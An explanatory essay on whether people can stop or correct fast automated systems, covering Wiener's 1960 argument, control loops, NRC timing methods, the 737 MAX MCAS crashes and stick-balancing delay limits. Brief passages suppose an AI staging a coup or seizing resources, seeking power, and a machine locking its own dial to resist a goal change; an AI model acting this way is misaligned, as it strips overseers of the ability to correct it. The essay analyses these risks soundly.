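# Can people intervene in automated systems that act faster than they do?

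## What it takes to stop or correct a machine that is already running

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, the electronics that time fuel injection in a car engine, the flight guidance of an airliner, and software agents that write code. Human intervention means stopping such a system, or changing what it does, after it has started. Most systems give people a way to do this, such as an off switch, a dial or a brake pedal. But many act too fast for a person to perceive and respond to each step. To stop one, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act before it is too late.

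The problem is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute a popular belief: that nothing can come out of a machine which its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore interfere with it, or change its policy, whenever they choose. Part of his evidence came from checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. (Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a reply in the same journal within the year.)

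What Wiener had to say about intervention does not depend on learning, though, or on the machine being clever. It depends on pace. He allowed that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build. He denied that they will necessarily understand it in less time than the machine takes to do its work, and if they do not, their criticism arrives when it is no longer of use. Near the end of the article he put the argument into one long sentence, which comes apart as follows:

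1. The machine's action is fast.
2. The action is irrevocable.
3. For these reasons, people do not have the data to intervene before the action is complete.
4. People who start such a machine had therefore better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's conclusion is conditional, and he did not claim that people can never interfere with a fast machine. Anyone who applies his conclusion to a particular system has to show that its premises hold there, and often one of them fails. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions bank fraud, where a bank may miss a fraudulent payment as it happens and still catch it in time to reverse it. The payment is fast but not irrevocable, so the bank does not have to detect the fraud immediately.

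Where Wiener's premises hold, people must be "quite sure" of a machine's purpose before they start it, which is hard in the cases where a mistake would matter most. His example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Designers therefore also have a reason to make intervention easier, by slowing the action down, making it reversible or getting information to people sooner.

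### Knowing when to press the button

A stop button does not by itself refute the third premise. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can no more stand up than a paralysed patient can, because he gets no signals from his muscles, tendons and organs about what position he is in or whether he is about to fall. Similarly, the person in charge of a fast machine can have a working stop button and be able to press it, but lack the information to know when to do so.

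Wiener's next illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, who has set a broom to carrying water and knows he wants it to stop, but does not know the charm. Wiener remarked that if the boy had to search for it in his master's library, he might drown before he found it. So even with a warning, a person can fail to stop a machine because finding out what to do uses up the remaining time.

A process can be too fast for people to correct even when it takes months. In Wiener's example of a bottle factory, the owner has programmed the plant for maximum productivity, and the stock of bottles nobody will buy may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have shut down the line within minutes on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. A monthly count of unsold stock would probably have saved him without any change to the machinery.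 Whether a process is too fast depends on how quickly it moves towards harm compared with how quickly somebody who can act finds out. Wiener traced the problem to any pairing of two operators on very different time scales, whichever of them is slower.

### The control loop and the person's place in it

Wiener called human action "a feedback action", a term from control engineering. A control loop repeatedly measures a process, compares the result with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) call these three functions sensing, decision-making and intervention in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. In a heating system, the goal is the temperature set on the thermostat, which engineers call the set-point. Anything that pushes the temperature away from the set-point is a disturbance, whether it is frost outside or a person opening a window.

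A person supervising a machine watches what it does, compares that with what they want, and steps in when the two differ. This forms a second feedback loop around the machine's own. The outer loop fails equally whether the person can't measure what the machine is doing or can't act to change it.

A person can have one of three common positions relative to the machine's loop. With a human in the loop, the machine stops at a fixed step and continues only after the person has decided or approved. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody watches closely enough to affect the current action, though somebody may review it later. Manheim and Homewood list later review separately, as "human-after-the-loop".

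Lack of time is mostly a problem for a person on the loop, who supervises a machine that acts without waiting for approval. If the machine must wait for approval, its supervisor can take as long as the delay does no harm, though the whole system then moves at the supervisor's pace. But having time to decide does not guarantee that the supervisor exercises judgment or affects the outcome. Manheim and Homewood warn that some designs include a person merely to approve a decision the computer has already made, in a system whose builders never meant it to respect a refusal.

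### Time needed and time available

A person can stop or correct a running machine before lasting harm only if

time needed < time available.

The time available runs from the start of the fault until its harm can no longer be undone or, for a crash, can no longer be avoided. The time needed is the sum of five shorter times. The table shows these five times for a driver who comes upon a wall and for Wiener's factory owner, with a few invented details.

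| Stage | The driver | The factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The wall comes into view | The accounts show unsold stock |
| Understand | It stands in the car's path | Demand has fallen; this is no late shipment |
| Decide | Brake, since there is no room to swerve | Stop the line, since a lower price will not clear the stock |
| Act | Foot moves to the pedal | Owner gives the order |
| Take effect | Brakes reach full force | Line runs down and halts |

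The first four stages match the ones that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to estimate how often reactor operators will fail at a task. The NRC calls them detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution in its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). They are based on a review of psychology and human factors research by Joe, Le Blanc, Morrow and others. The NRC's fifth item is coordination between teams. The time an action takes to work is separate, but it must be added to the total time because a correct order that takes effect too late is no better than no order. Chin and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor rightly prescribes antibiotics, but the infection spreads while the pharmacy is slow to supply them.

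#### The car and the wall

Wiener's picture of human slowness was a driver whose car may already have hit a wall by the time he can react to what he sees. He gave no numbers, but round ones show how the condition works. Suppose that the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), that the wall comes into view 60 m ahead, and that the brakes take 8 m/s off the speed every second. The car needs a distance of

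d = vt + v²/2a

to come to rest, where v is the speed, t the time from first sight to full braking, and a the deceleration. The second term comes to 625/16, or about 39 m, no matter who or what applies the brakes. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 s travels 37.5 m before the brakes bite. He needs about 77 m in all and hits the wall at roughly 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. An automatic brake with a delay of 0.1 s uses up only 2.5 m, and the car stops after about 42 m.

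In this example, braking must begin within 0.84 s. The car is 60 m from the wall and travelling at 25 m/s, and it needs 39 m to brake, which leaves 21 m for reacting. A reaction of 1.5 s is therefore too slow, even though the car would take 2.4 s to reach the wall at a steady speed. After 0.84 s the crash is certain, though the wall is still 39 m away and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Many processes have a deadline like this, well before the damage occurs, and a supervisor who waits for the damage will act too late to prevent it.

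The same driver could also stop in time without reacting faster. If he could see the wall from 80 m, his reaction time of 1.5 s would be short enough. If he drove at half the speed, he would have about 4 s to react instead of 0.84 s, because the braking distance falls with the square of the speed and the car takes longer to cover the remaining distance.

#### When the times are uncertain

In practice, the time a supervisor needs and the time a fault allows both vary, and nuclear regulators have had to deal with this in detail. One question is when to start counting the available time. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide for judging whether crews can keep a reactor safe by hand during a fire, counts it from the moment a cue appears. That suits a control room full of alarms. In the bottle factory, it would leave out the six months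 without a cue, which are the owner's whole problem, so the definition above starts at the fault.

The fire guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under somewhat varying conditions with a high rate of success, so a single successful drill is not enough to show reliability.

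The 2022 method puts a number on the difference. It treats the time required and the time available as ranges of possible values, each with its own probability, and calculates the chance Pt that the first exceeds the second. Suppose that operators need 8 minutes on average and have 10 on average, that both times vary independently along a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of each is 2 minutes. The averages leave two minutes to spare, and yet the operators run out of time in about 24% of cases. The NRC then adds the chance Pc that they make a mistake although they had time enough:

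P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With a Pc of 5%, the overall chance of failure in this example is about 28%. Pt assumes people work at a normal pace. Errors caused by feeling hurried count toward Pc, so a shortage of time can raise both terms.

The same method counts on operators to repair their own mistake only if four conditions are met. The repair must still be possible, because some steps are irreversible; there must be a cue that reveals the mistake; at least one crew member must have the job of watching for it; and the cue must come early enough to leave time for the repair. These conditions are roughly the opposite of those Wiener said make intervention hopeless, and regulators require them before giving a plant any credit for intervention.

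### What it means to be in control

People usually stop a machine as a means to some other goal. A factory owner, for example, might shut down a line to keep the business solvent. Chin and colleagues base their definition of control on such goals. They criticize writers who warn about losing control of AI for rarely saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who plays the lottery without cheating doesn't control whether they win, because they can't win reliably.

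The definition mentions only setting and achieving goals, but Chin and colleagues explain that it also implies being able to reset them, since circumstances change and some goals fail. Their example is a tourist driving to the airport. He can change his route if the road is blocked, book another flight if he is too late, or call off the trip if there is extreme weather at the destination. If he refuses to leave his original route, he loses the whole holiday to keep to one part of the plan. The bottle factory goes wrong in the same way. The line achieves the owner's goal well, but he has still lost control, because that goal has stopped serving his larger one and he changes it six months too late.

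Besides the ability to set and reset goals, Chin and colleagues say control requires a working control loop, enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise (which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety), and parts whose own goals agree sufficiently with those of the whole. Delay can breach more than one of these requirements, since they class a driver who brakes slightly too late as a failure of the loop, and a thermostat that takes several hours to register a change in temperature as a lack of capacity. They leave it to context how plausible and how reliable is enough, so their definition alone cannot settle whether a given supervisor is in control of a given machine. The narrower question of whether the supervisor can stop the machine can be tested by comparing the time needed with the time available.

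Manheim and Homewood use "control" differently, to mean operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for work that happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and that serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. The two overlap when a person watches a system live and steps in, which they call active oversight, and any oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control. They argue that active oversight works only when the supervisor understands the system and can intervene before its decisions do damage. Either condition can fail without the other. Fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise. Code changes that a language model makes to a large program might wait for a reviewer, but often even the program's developers do not know what the changes will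 do, and more time would not help them much.

Engineers handle fuel injection by getting the purpose right beforehand, which is the answer Wiener gives in his conclusion. They work out what the pump may do in every situation it will meet, build in those limits, and leave people out of the loop. This works because the job is narrow and the designers know the system. Manheim and Homewood argue that the method fails when the context changes or when nobody has set limits on what the system may do, because designers then cannot specify them in advance.

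## What the thermostat comparison shows about intervening

When designers cannot set a machine's limits in advance, people have to correct it while it runs, and their success depends partly on where they intervene. Writers on the control of machines often use the thermostat as an example because its owner can change its goal, and it is simple enough that a few lines of algebra can show what each kind of intervention achieves.

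### A thermostat, step by step

Many thermostats only switch the heating on and off. The arithmetic is easier for a proportional one, which gives more heat the further the room is below the set-point. It repeats four steps:

1. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, say 19 °C.
2. The controller subtracts this from the set-point, say 20 °C, and gets an error of 1 degree.
3. It multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain K, and sets the heating to the result.
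4. The room warms or cools, and the sensor measures it again.

It helps to count heat in degrees, by how much it would eventually warm the room. Suppose that the room would settle at 10 °C without heating and that K is 9. An error of 1 degree then produces 9 degrees of heat, which keeps the room at 19 °C. (The room never quite reaches 20 °C, because this controller gives no heat when there is no error. Engineers usually remove the leftover error by adding a term that grows for as long as the error lasts.)

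Let N be the temperature of the unheated room, D a disturbance, S the set-point and T the temperature at which the room settles. The heating adds K(S − T), so

T = N + D + K(S − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (N + D)/(1 + K) + KS/(1 + K).

The loop reduces a disturbance to 1/(1 + K) of its size, while a change in the set-point moves the temperature by K/(1 + K) of that change. With K = 9, these factors are one tenth and nine tenths. The table shows how five interventions affect a room that starts at 19 °C with 9 degrees of heating.

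| Intervention | Heating afterwards | Room afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window that would cool an unheated room by 10 degrees | 18 degrees | 18 °C |
| Bring in a portable heater worth 10 degrees | 0 degrees | 20 °C |
| Turn the dial up by 5 degrees | 13.5 degrees | 23.5 °C |
| Put a lamp under the sensor, so that it reads 5 degrees too high | 4.5 degrees | 14.5 °C |
| Switch the thermostat off | 0 degrees | 10 °C |

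Somebody who feels cold and brings in a portable heater warms the room by only 1 degree, because the thermostat turns the radiators down as the temperature rises. Turning the dial up 5 degrees would have warmed the room by 4.5. The thermostat measures only temperature, so it counteracts a person's attempt to help just as it counteracts cold air from an open window.

The two factors always add up to 1, so a loop that resists pushes more strongly also follows its dial more closely. With a gain of 99, the open window would change the room's temperature by only a tenth of a degree, while turning the dial would change it by 99% of the amount set. A machine's resistance to pushes therefore doesn't show that people cannot redirect it.

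An intervention can still work if it is large enough. The first portable heater has already brought the radiators down to zero, so the thermostat can't turn them down any further, and a second heater of the same size would warm the room by its full 10 degrees.

The lamp example is more relevant to real accidents. A sensor error changes the room temperature by 90% of the error's size, the same fraction as for a turn of the dial, but in the opposite direction. The controller in the cold room receives a reading of 19.5 °C and works as designed, and a higher gain would bring the room even closer to the wrong temperature.

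The room eventually settles at these temperatures. The formula doesn't show how long that takes, and a high gain combined with a reaction delay can stop the room from settling at all.

### The automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, pilots tried to counteract a control loop that was acting on a false reading. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

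*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It activated in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, when one of two sensors showed an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse its action at any time with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high 5 seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

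#### Three flights

The fault first occurred on a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, and that crew landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and this happened several more times. The crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain moved two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

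The next day, a different Lion Air crew took off in the same aircraft with the same disagreement between the sensors. After two rounds of automatic trim and correction, the flaps were out for almost 2 minutes, and MCAS does not act when the flaps are out. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in 6 minutes, an average of at least once every 18 seconds. The crew countered each input with the trim switches, though the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died. The trade publication AirInsight, citing the final accident report, gives a total of 26 activations.

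On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the faulty left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began to correct the trim about 3 seconds after MCAS stopped, but he undid only part of the change. MCAS acted again 5 seconds after he finished, and he fully countered this second input. The crew then talked about the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them.

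That stopped MCAS, but it left the stabilizer tilted nose-down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two short nose-up trim inputs, which suggests the motor was on again. MCAS acted 5 seconds later and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

#### Where the corrections went

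The trim switches changed the position of the stabilizer, which was MCAS's output, but not the reading that activated MCAS or the threshold it used. In this respect the pilots were like the person with the portable heater, though the mechanism differed. A proportional thermostat counteracts a change as it happens, while MCAS began to undo the pilots' correction 5 seconds after they finished making it. Because the sensor was wrong, pushing the nose down did not bring the reading back to normal either, so nothing in MCAS's rules made it stop.

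The cutout switches opened the loop, which was enough for the first crew but not for the Ethiopian Airlines crew. By the time they used the switches, the aircraft was no longer in a state they could safely leave it in. Stopping a machine doesn't necessarily reverse what it has already done.

#### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had rated unintended MCAS action as a "major" hazard, a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement of the stabilizer, need no exceptional skill or strength, and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. The last assumption came from a flight test guide of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which added that such forces therefore do not last "for any significant duration". Immediate action would require pilots to detect the problem,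 understand it and decide what to do in almost no time.

Boeing tested the fault on pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which on the real flights also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the test left out much of what made the fault hard to understand. Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB found that all three crews, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB did not set out to judge the pilots.

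The pilots also had little chance to learn what they were correcting. The final Indonesian report on the first crash, quoted in The Independent, said the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made the problem difficult to diagnose. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

Boeing's revised software dealt with both the false reading and the repetition. According to the aviation news site Air101 (2019), FAA deputy administrator Dan Elwell told Congress that the new MCAS cannot operate when the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can also operate only once, unless the problem has been "completely resolved". The sensors on all three flights differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so under this rule MCAS would not have acted on any of them.

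### What writers conclude from feedback

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) contrasts the thermostat, which returns to a set-point, with more complex feedback systems, which can easily elude even well-trained operators. The essay traces this difficulty to a gap between what people can specify about a program beforehand and what it does when it runs.

The 737 MAX supports the claim about trained operators, but complexity was not the main problem. The rule MCAS followed can be stated in a few sentences. The pilots did not recognize what MCAS was doing because they had not learned about it and because it acted on a false reading amid many other alarms. Elkus comes closer to this problem in a later remark on the sorcerer's apprentice, a story told from the designer's point of view rather than an operator's or user's. The person best placed to correct a machine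 often had no part in designing it and may not know that it can be adjusted.

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley (2024) borrows a distinction from control theory. An open-loop system, such as a heater on a timer, carries out a plan without using the results to change it, while a closed-loop system feeds its results back into its input. Worley argues that closed-loop AI is more likely to threaten human existence, because an open-loop system can't improve itself and so depends on a person who can apply judgment when improving it.

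The thermostat formula partly supports the idea that open loops are easier to correct. A heater on a timer has a gain of zero, so a portable heater that can add 10 degrees warms the room by the full 10. But an open window that can remove 10 degrees also cools the room by the full 10, and somebody has to be there to notice. In Wiener's bottle factory, a loop that slowed the line as unsold bottles piled up would have protected the owner better than his own attention did.

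Worley is mainly concerned with a further kind of loop, in which a machine uses its results to change how it works. An ordinary thermostat adjusts the heat many times a day but never changes its gain or its rule, so its safety record is weak evidence about machines that do. For those machines, Worley suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI, and guesses that this would make people "perhaps" 20% safer.

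Worley's own objections show that such a rule would be hard to apply. No physical system is truly open-loop, and anyone can combine two open-loop systems into a closed one. A language model's behaviour may change because of what it has stored in memory, even if its parameters stay the same. A reader of the essay replied that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. The factories' engineers limit how far and how fast the controller can change anything, which suggests that a regulator might do better to ask what limits a loop has than whether it is closed.

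Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays on a science blog, draws almost the opposite lesson from the thermostat. It recommends building AI as a set of negative feedback loops. Such a system tries to bring its errors to zero and then stops, whereas a system that maximizes a reward can always seek more. In one example, a postal AI that minimizes delivery time might stage a coup to stop people from sending parcels, but it would become inactive once there were no parcels left to deliver.

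This safety is modest, and it depends on what the loop controls. Slime Mold Time Mold warns against giving a loop a rate of change as its set-point. If a greenhouse controller has to double the number of plants every week, 100 plants become more than 100 million in 20 weeks, and the controller registers no error at any point. A reader also objected that the postal AI might seize as much matter as possible so that nobody could ever send a parcel again. Slime Mold Time Mold answers such worries by saying that people, dogs and squid don't spend all their spare time gathering power. That is evidence about animals with limited abilities, and Slime Mold Time Mold also accepts that a system may seek more power when it lacks enough to correct its errors.

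A loop settles only if its sensor is right and its set-point is within reach, and MCAS never settled on the Lion Air flight. Even a loop that does settle may be hard to correct. A thermostat that has settled at the wrong temperature counteracts a portable heater as strongly as one that has settled at the right temperature. Stability limits the damage a loop does by itself, but a person who wants to change the result still needs the dial or the switch.

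### Does setting the goal keep people in control?

Some writers reject the worry because they think machines only carry out human purposes. Arthur Samuel argued this in his September 1960 reply to Wiener. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). In a longer extract, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He made one exception, for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning".

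Samuel's reply is a good objection to one part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to slaves whose masters want them to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought that more capable machines brought humanity closer to the machine rule that the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen. A reader could take this to mean that machines will develop purposes of their own, and Samuel could reasonably ask where those purposes would come from.

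But the argument about speed doesn't require a machine to have a will or be clever. Samuel shows, at most, that everything a machine does follows from its instructions. To show that people can intervene, he would also have to show that they can know what follows from those instructions before the harm is permanent. His own checkers program, which could beat him, is an example of how much can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer foreseeing it.

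The stories Wiener told alongside his argument make the same point. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. His son is then killed in factory machinery, and the company pays the man £200 in consolation. The paw delivers what he asked for, and the story doesn't require it to have aims of its own. The trouble arises in the steps by which a machine gets from its goal to its actions, which Samuel called subsidiary intentions.

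MCAS fits Samuel's description well, since Boeing's engineers had written the rule behind every nose-down command. The faulty sensor was a malfunction and so fell under his exception. But malfunctions are among the main reasons people need to intervene, so a guarantee of control that excludes them gives a pilot little help.

There was also an older disagreement about what a purpose is. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener's cybernetics drew no essential distinction between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because feedback controls both. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) used a similar example against the objection that machines can't have motives, writing that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". Knowing that a missile has no will doesn't help someone escape it.

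Samuel did not change his mind. In drafts of a review for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. He preferred an earlier paper by Wiener, which said that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he thought this conclusion still held. Yet a person who has built a stupid mistake into a fast machine has the problem that Wiener described in 1960. By this stage Samuel mostly disagreed with Wiener about how much harm such mistakes would do. Showing that machines have no will does not answer that question, which requires evidence.

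The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, made a similar case against the physicist Max Tegmark, who had compared the development of AI to a meteorite heading for Earth. The group argues that people decide which tasks AI performs and set its objectives. It says that machines have no values because they are not alive, and that they depend on people for energy and materials and "have an on-off switch". To become truly autonomous, it argues, a machine would have to preserve and reproduce itself independently of human will.

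One of the essay's own examples weakens the inference that people control a system because they set its goals. The essay discusses drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 and, according to a UN report it quotes, could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". People had chosen what the drones would attack, but without a data link they could not have called off an attack that went wrong.

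The Internet Governance Project concedes that such systems can get out of control, as a car or a high-speed train can, and insists that the people who built and deployed them remain responsible. That view of responsibility is reasonable, and Wiener did not dispute it, but he was asking whether those people could still act in time. The 737 MAX had an off switch that, as far as anyone knows, worked every time a pilot used it, but a working switch does not ensure that a pilot will use it in time.

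### A thermostat has no model of its own dial

A thermostat's dial is easy to turn because the thermostat measures only the temperature of the room. It compares that temperature with the set-point, but it doesn't measure the dial, predict that someone will turn it or calculate how warm the room will be afterwards. Turning the dial therefore creates an error only once the new set-point is in place, and the heating then reduces that error by bringing the room to the new temperature.

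To counteract a person turning its dial as it counteracts an open window, the machine would need a model in which the dial can change, a way to judge the results by the old set-point, and a means of keeping the dial where it is. Suppose a controller set to 20 °C could predict that a turn to 15 °C would leave the room 5 degrees too cold by its current setting. If it could also lock the dial, doing so would reduce the predicted error. The 90% in the thermostat formula is based on the assumption that nothing like this happens between the person's hand and the set-point, so it can't be applied to a machine that has a reason to protect its goal.

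## How reaction delay limits what a person can hold steady

Many processes are unstable, which means that a small deviation grows unless something corrects it. A heated room is stable, because its temperature settles even if the thermostat fails. In an unstable process, a late correction has to deal with a larger deviation than a prompt one. The usual example is a stick balanced upright on a fingertip. A shorter stick falls faster, so the shortest stick a person can balance is a good measure of how much delay that person can tolerate.

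### The shortest stick

Let φ be the stick's tilt from the vertical. For small tilts, and with the hand at rest, gravity makes the tilt accelerate in proportion to itself:

φ″ = p²φ, with p² = 3g/2L,

where L is the length of the stick and g is 9.81 m/s². The tilt soon grows at the rate p, which means that it doubles every 0.69/p seconds. A stick of 1 m doubles its tilt about every 0.18 s, and one of 25 cm takes half as long.

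A person moves the hand to bring the stick back, but responds to what the stick was doing a short time τ ago. Suppose that the correction depends on the tilt and on the speed of tilting, with strengths k and c:

φ″(t) = p²φ(t) − kφ(t − τ) − cφ′(t − τ).

For slow movements, the old tilt is roughly φ − τφ′ + τ²φ″/2 and the old speed is roughly φ′ − τφ″. Putting these in gives

(1 − cτ + kτ²/2)φ″ = −(k − p²)φ − (c − kτ)φ′.

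The stick returns to the vertical only if all three brackets are positive:

1. k must exceed p², so that the correction is stronger than gravity.
2. c must exceed kτ. A stick on its way back up was further over a moment ago, so a person who responds to the old tilt pushes too hard and sends it past the vertical. The response to speed has to make up for this.
3. cτ must not be too large, because the speed is out of date as well. With k and c at their lowest permitted values, the first bracket becomes 1 − p²τ²/2.

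The last condition requires p²τ² to be less than 2, and so the stick must be longer than

L = (3/4)gτ².

*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) sets out the full calculation, which does not assume slow movements and gives the same limit. As the stick gets shorter, the range of strengths that work shrinks to a single point and then vanishes.

With a delay of 0.2 s, the shortest stick that can be balanced is 0.29 m long. The length rises with the square of the delay, so with 0.3 s it is 0.66 m. These figures are close to what people achieve. *Mechatronical models and tools in human balance and motion control* (Kovács, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the same research group, reports that the delay in fingertip balancing is typically 0.20 to 0.25 s and that even experts cannot balance a stick shorter than 0.3 m.

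### Experiments with added delay

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger tested the square law by making people's delays longer. Their 27 participants, mostly students, moved a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. The program drew every stick 23 cm tall but made it fall as a stick of the simulated length would. A participant passed at a given length by keeping the stick within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 s in at least one of five attempts. The researchers shortened the stick after each pass and lengthened it after each failure, halving the size of the change each time from 1 m to about 6 cm. They repeated this procedure with added delays of 50 to 300 ms, in steps of 50 ms.

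The researchers also had to measure the existing delay. Participants took 227 ms on average to press a button when a light flashed, and 258 ms when they had to choose between two buttons. To measure the delay during balancing, the researchers blanked the screen for half a second and timed the first large correction after the stick reappeared, which took 270 ms on average. The computer contributed another 122 ms. The total was about 0.39 s before the researchers added any delay, and about 0.69 s with the longest added delay. According to the formula, the shortest stick a person could balance is 1.1 m at 0.39 s and 3.5 m at 0.69 s.

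The square law held fairly well, accounting for more than 85% of the variation in the length of the shortest stick for 21 of the 27 people. But every participant needed a longer stick than the minimum the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in judging the stick's movement and in carrying out the correction, since a longer stick tolerates larger errors. If all the errors concerned the tilt, the average participant's stick left room for an error of 14% (range 3% to 28%). If they all concerned the speed of tilting, the average was 40%.

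By the same equations, the range for tilt corresponds to sticks between 1.6 and 4.5 times the theoretical minimum length, and the average of 14% corresponds to a stick about 2.8 times the minimum. For a stick of fixed length, the average participant could therefore tolerate only about 60% of the delay that the formula permits. The participants were beginners with about an hour's practice, so these results are probably a fair guide to somebody facing an unfamiliar emergency but too pessimistic for a trained operator.

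*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs and Insperger, 2022), a later study with the same short title, simulated both ordinary mechanics and a first-order world. In ordinary (second-order) mechanics, a push changes an object's speed. In the first-order world, a push sets the speed directly, and the object stops when the push stops. Twelve people practised in each world, in six sessions on different days. Theory predicts that the length of the shortest stick a person can balance in the first-order world is proportional to the delay. Doubling the delay would therefore double that length, rather than quadruple it as in ordinary mechanics.

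In every session, the results followed both predictions, though less closely in the second-order world. Kovacs and Insperger suggest that people find second-order motion harder to learn, at least on a screen. For one participant shown in the thesis, the results in the second-order world began as a nearly straight line and bent towards the square law over the six sessions.

The two laws look different because the growth rate depends on length differently. Halving the stick's length doubles the growth rate in the first-order world but raises it by only 41% in ordinary mechanics. Measured in doubling times, the limits are similar and don't depend on the stick's length. The delay must be shorter than about 2.0 doubling times in ordinary mechanics and 2.9 in the first-order world.

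### Delay measured in doubling times

The same reasoning applies to processes that have nothing to do with balance. The simplest growing process is one in which a deviation x grows in proportion to its size, as a debt does at compound interest. Suppose that a supervisor corrects it in proportion to its size τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = px(t) − kx(t − τ).

If x changes slowly, its old value is about x − τx′, and the equation becomes

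(1 − kτ)x′ = −(k − p)x.

The deviation shrinks if k is greater than p and kτ is less than 1. A correction weaker than p cannot keep up with the growth. One that is too strong goes on pushing after the deviation has gone, because the supervisor is still responding to old news. Both conditions can hold only if pτ is less than 1, so

τ < 1/p = 1.44 doubling times.

An exact calculation allows a somewhat larger k but gives the same limit on the delay. For a process that doubles every 10 s, a supervisor who corrects in this way must respond within about 14 s. With a longer delay, no value of k holds the process steady, and stronger corrections only make the swings larger.

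The limit of 2.9 doubling times for the first-order stick is twice as high because the person there also responds to the speed of change. Control engineers have a rule of thumb that gives a limit between these two. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), from a course at Lund University in Sweden, teaches that a control loop has to act faster than the process grows, while a delay of τ limits the loop's speed to about 1.6/τ. The loop can't meet both conditions once the delay exceeds about 2.3 doubling times. The lecture's example of an unstable process is a bicycle, whose lean doubles every 0.27 s by the lecture's figures. A rider with a delay of 0.3 s is well within the limit, which helps to explain why most people can learn to ride a bicycle but few can balance a 40 cm stick.

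### Delay magnifies errors

These limits assume a particular way of correcting. A cleverer controller might do better, so it would be useful to have a limit that applies to all of them. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give one that holds for any linear controller, whether it is a person or a computer. If a process grows at the rate p and the loop has a delay τ, then errors in measuring the process reappear in the process itself, magnified in the worst case by at least

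e^(pτ) = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

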